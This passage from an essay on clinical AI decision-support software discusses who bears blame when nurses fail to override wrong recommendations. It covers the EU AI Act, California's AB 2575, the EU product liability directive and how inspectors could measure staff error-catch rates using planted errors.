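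Suppose two hospitals use the same software, which gives each of them 100 wrong recommendations a year. Staff follow 40 of them at the first hospital, which has a cluttered display and too few nurses, and 20 at the second. Anyone who investigates a single case at the first hospital will find a nurse who failed to override the software. They would have to compare the two hospitals to see that about half of these failures came from the first hospital's display and staffing, which disciplining nurses would not fix.

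The wording of the AI Act partly answers this objection, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it. Missing an error does not put a nurse in breach of either article, even when the hospital is in breach for giving the nurse no training, authority or support.

But fines under the Act are separate from lawsuits and professional discipline, where an individual can still be blamed. If a faulty recommendation injures a patient, the system's vendor may argue that the clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the vendor's own liability. The second clause of AB 2575 would have banned that defence. Vendors could still have argued that the clinician was partly at fault, so a jury could have divided the blame.

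Europe is adopting a similar rule. A new product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer remains fully liable to the injured person for a defect even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. It cannot avoid a claim just because a doctor was involved in the decision. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the money from whoever else was at fault, so a hospital's insurer could still end up paying.

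Complete immunity for clinicians would go too far. Reviewers considered most outright rejections of red alerts at Penda's clinics in Kenya unjustified, and a law that protected every override would have protected those. A fairer test is whether a competent colleague with the same screen, workload and information would probably have made the same mistake. If so, the design or the employer is mainly at fault.

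### How a regulator could check

That test needs data, and paperwork will not supply it, because every hospital can name a person responsible for oversight. A regulator could measure how often staff catch errors. If a system makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them are wrong and staff catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, then

errors that get through = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*).

If a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and staff catch half of the errors, 250 errors get through. The hospital could halve that number by raising the catch rate to 75%, or the vendor could do it by halving the error rate. A regulator could limit how many errors get through and let the hospital and vendor decide how to meet the limit.

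To estimate *c*, inspectors would mix wrong recommendations into simulated cases. They would also need to include correct ones, because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. If staff caught 45 of 60 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between 63% and 84%. That range is narrow enough to identify a hospital where staff catch few errors, but too wide to rank two good ones. Staff may also be more alert in a test, so inspectors should treat the result as an upper estimate.

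Inspectors could check time and authority more directly. They could multiply the number of alerts per shift by the minutes each one takes and compare the total with the staff time available. They could review a sample of recent overrides to see what happened to the patient and whether the clinician faced consequences. They could visit at night, ask a nurse to find someone who can change a schedule or suspend a faulty alert, and time how long it takes. At an HCA hospital, this last test would help settle whether the nurses or the company are right about who can override Timpani.
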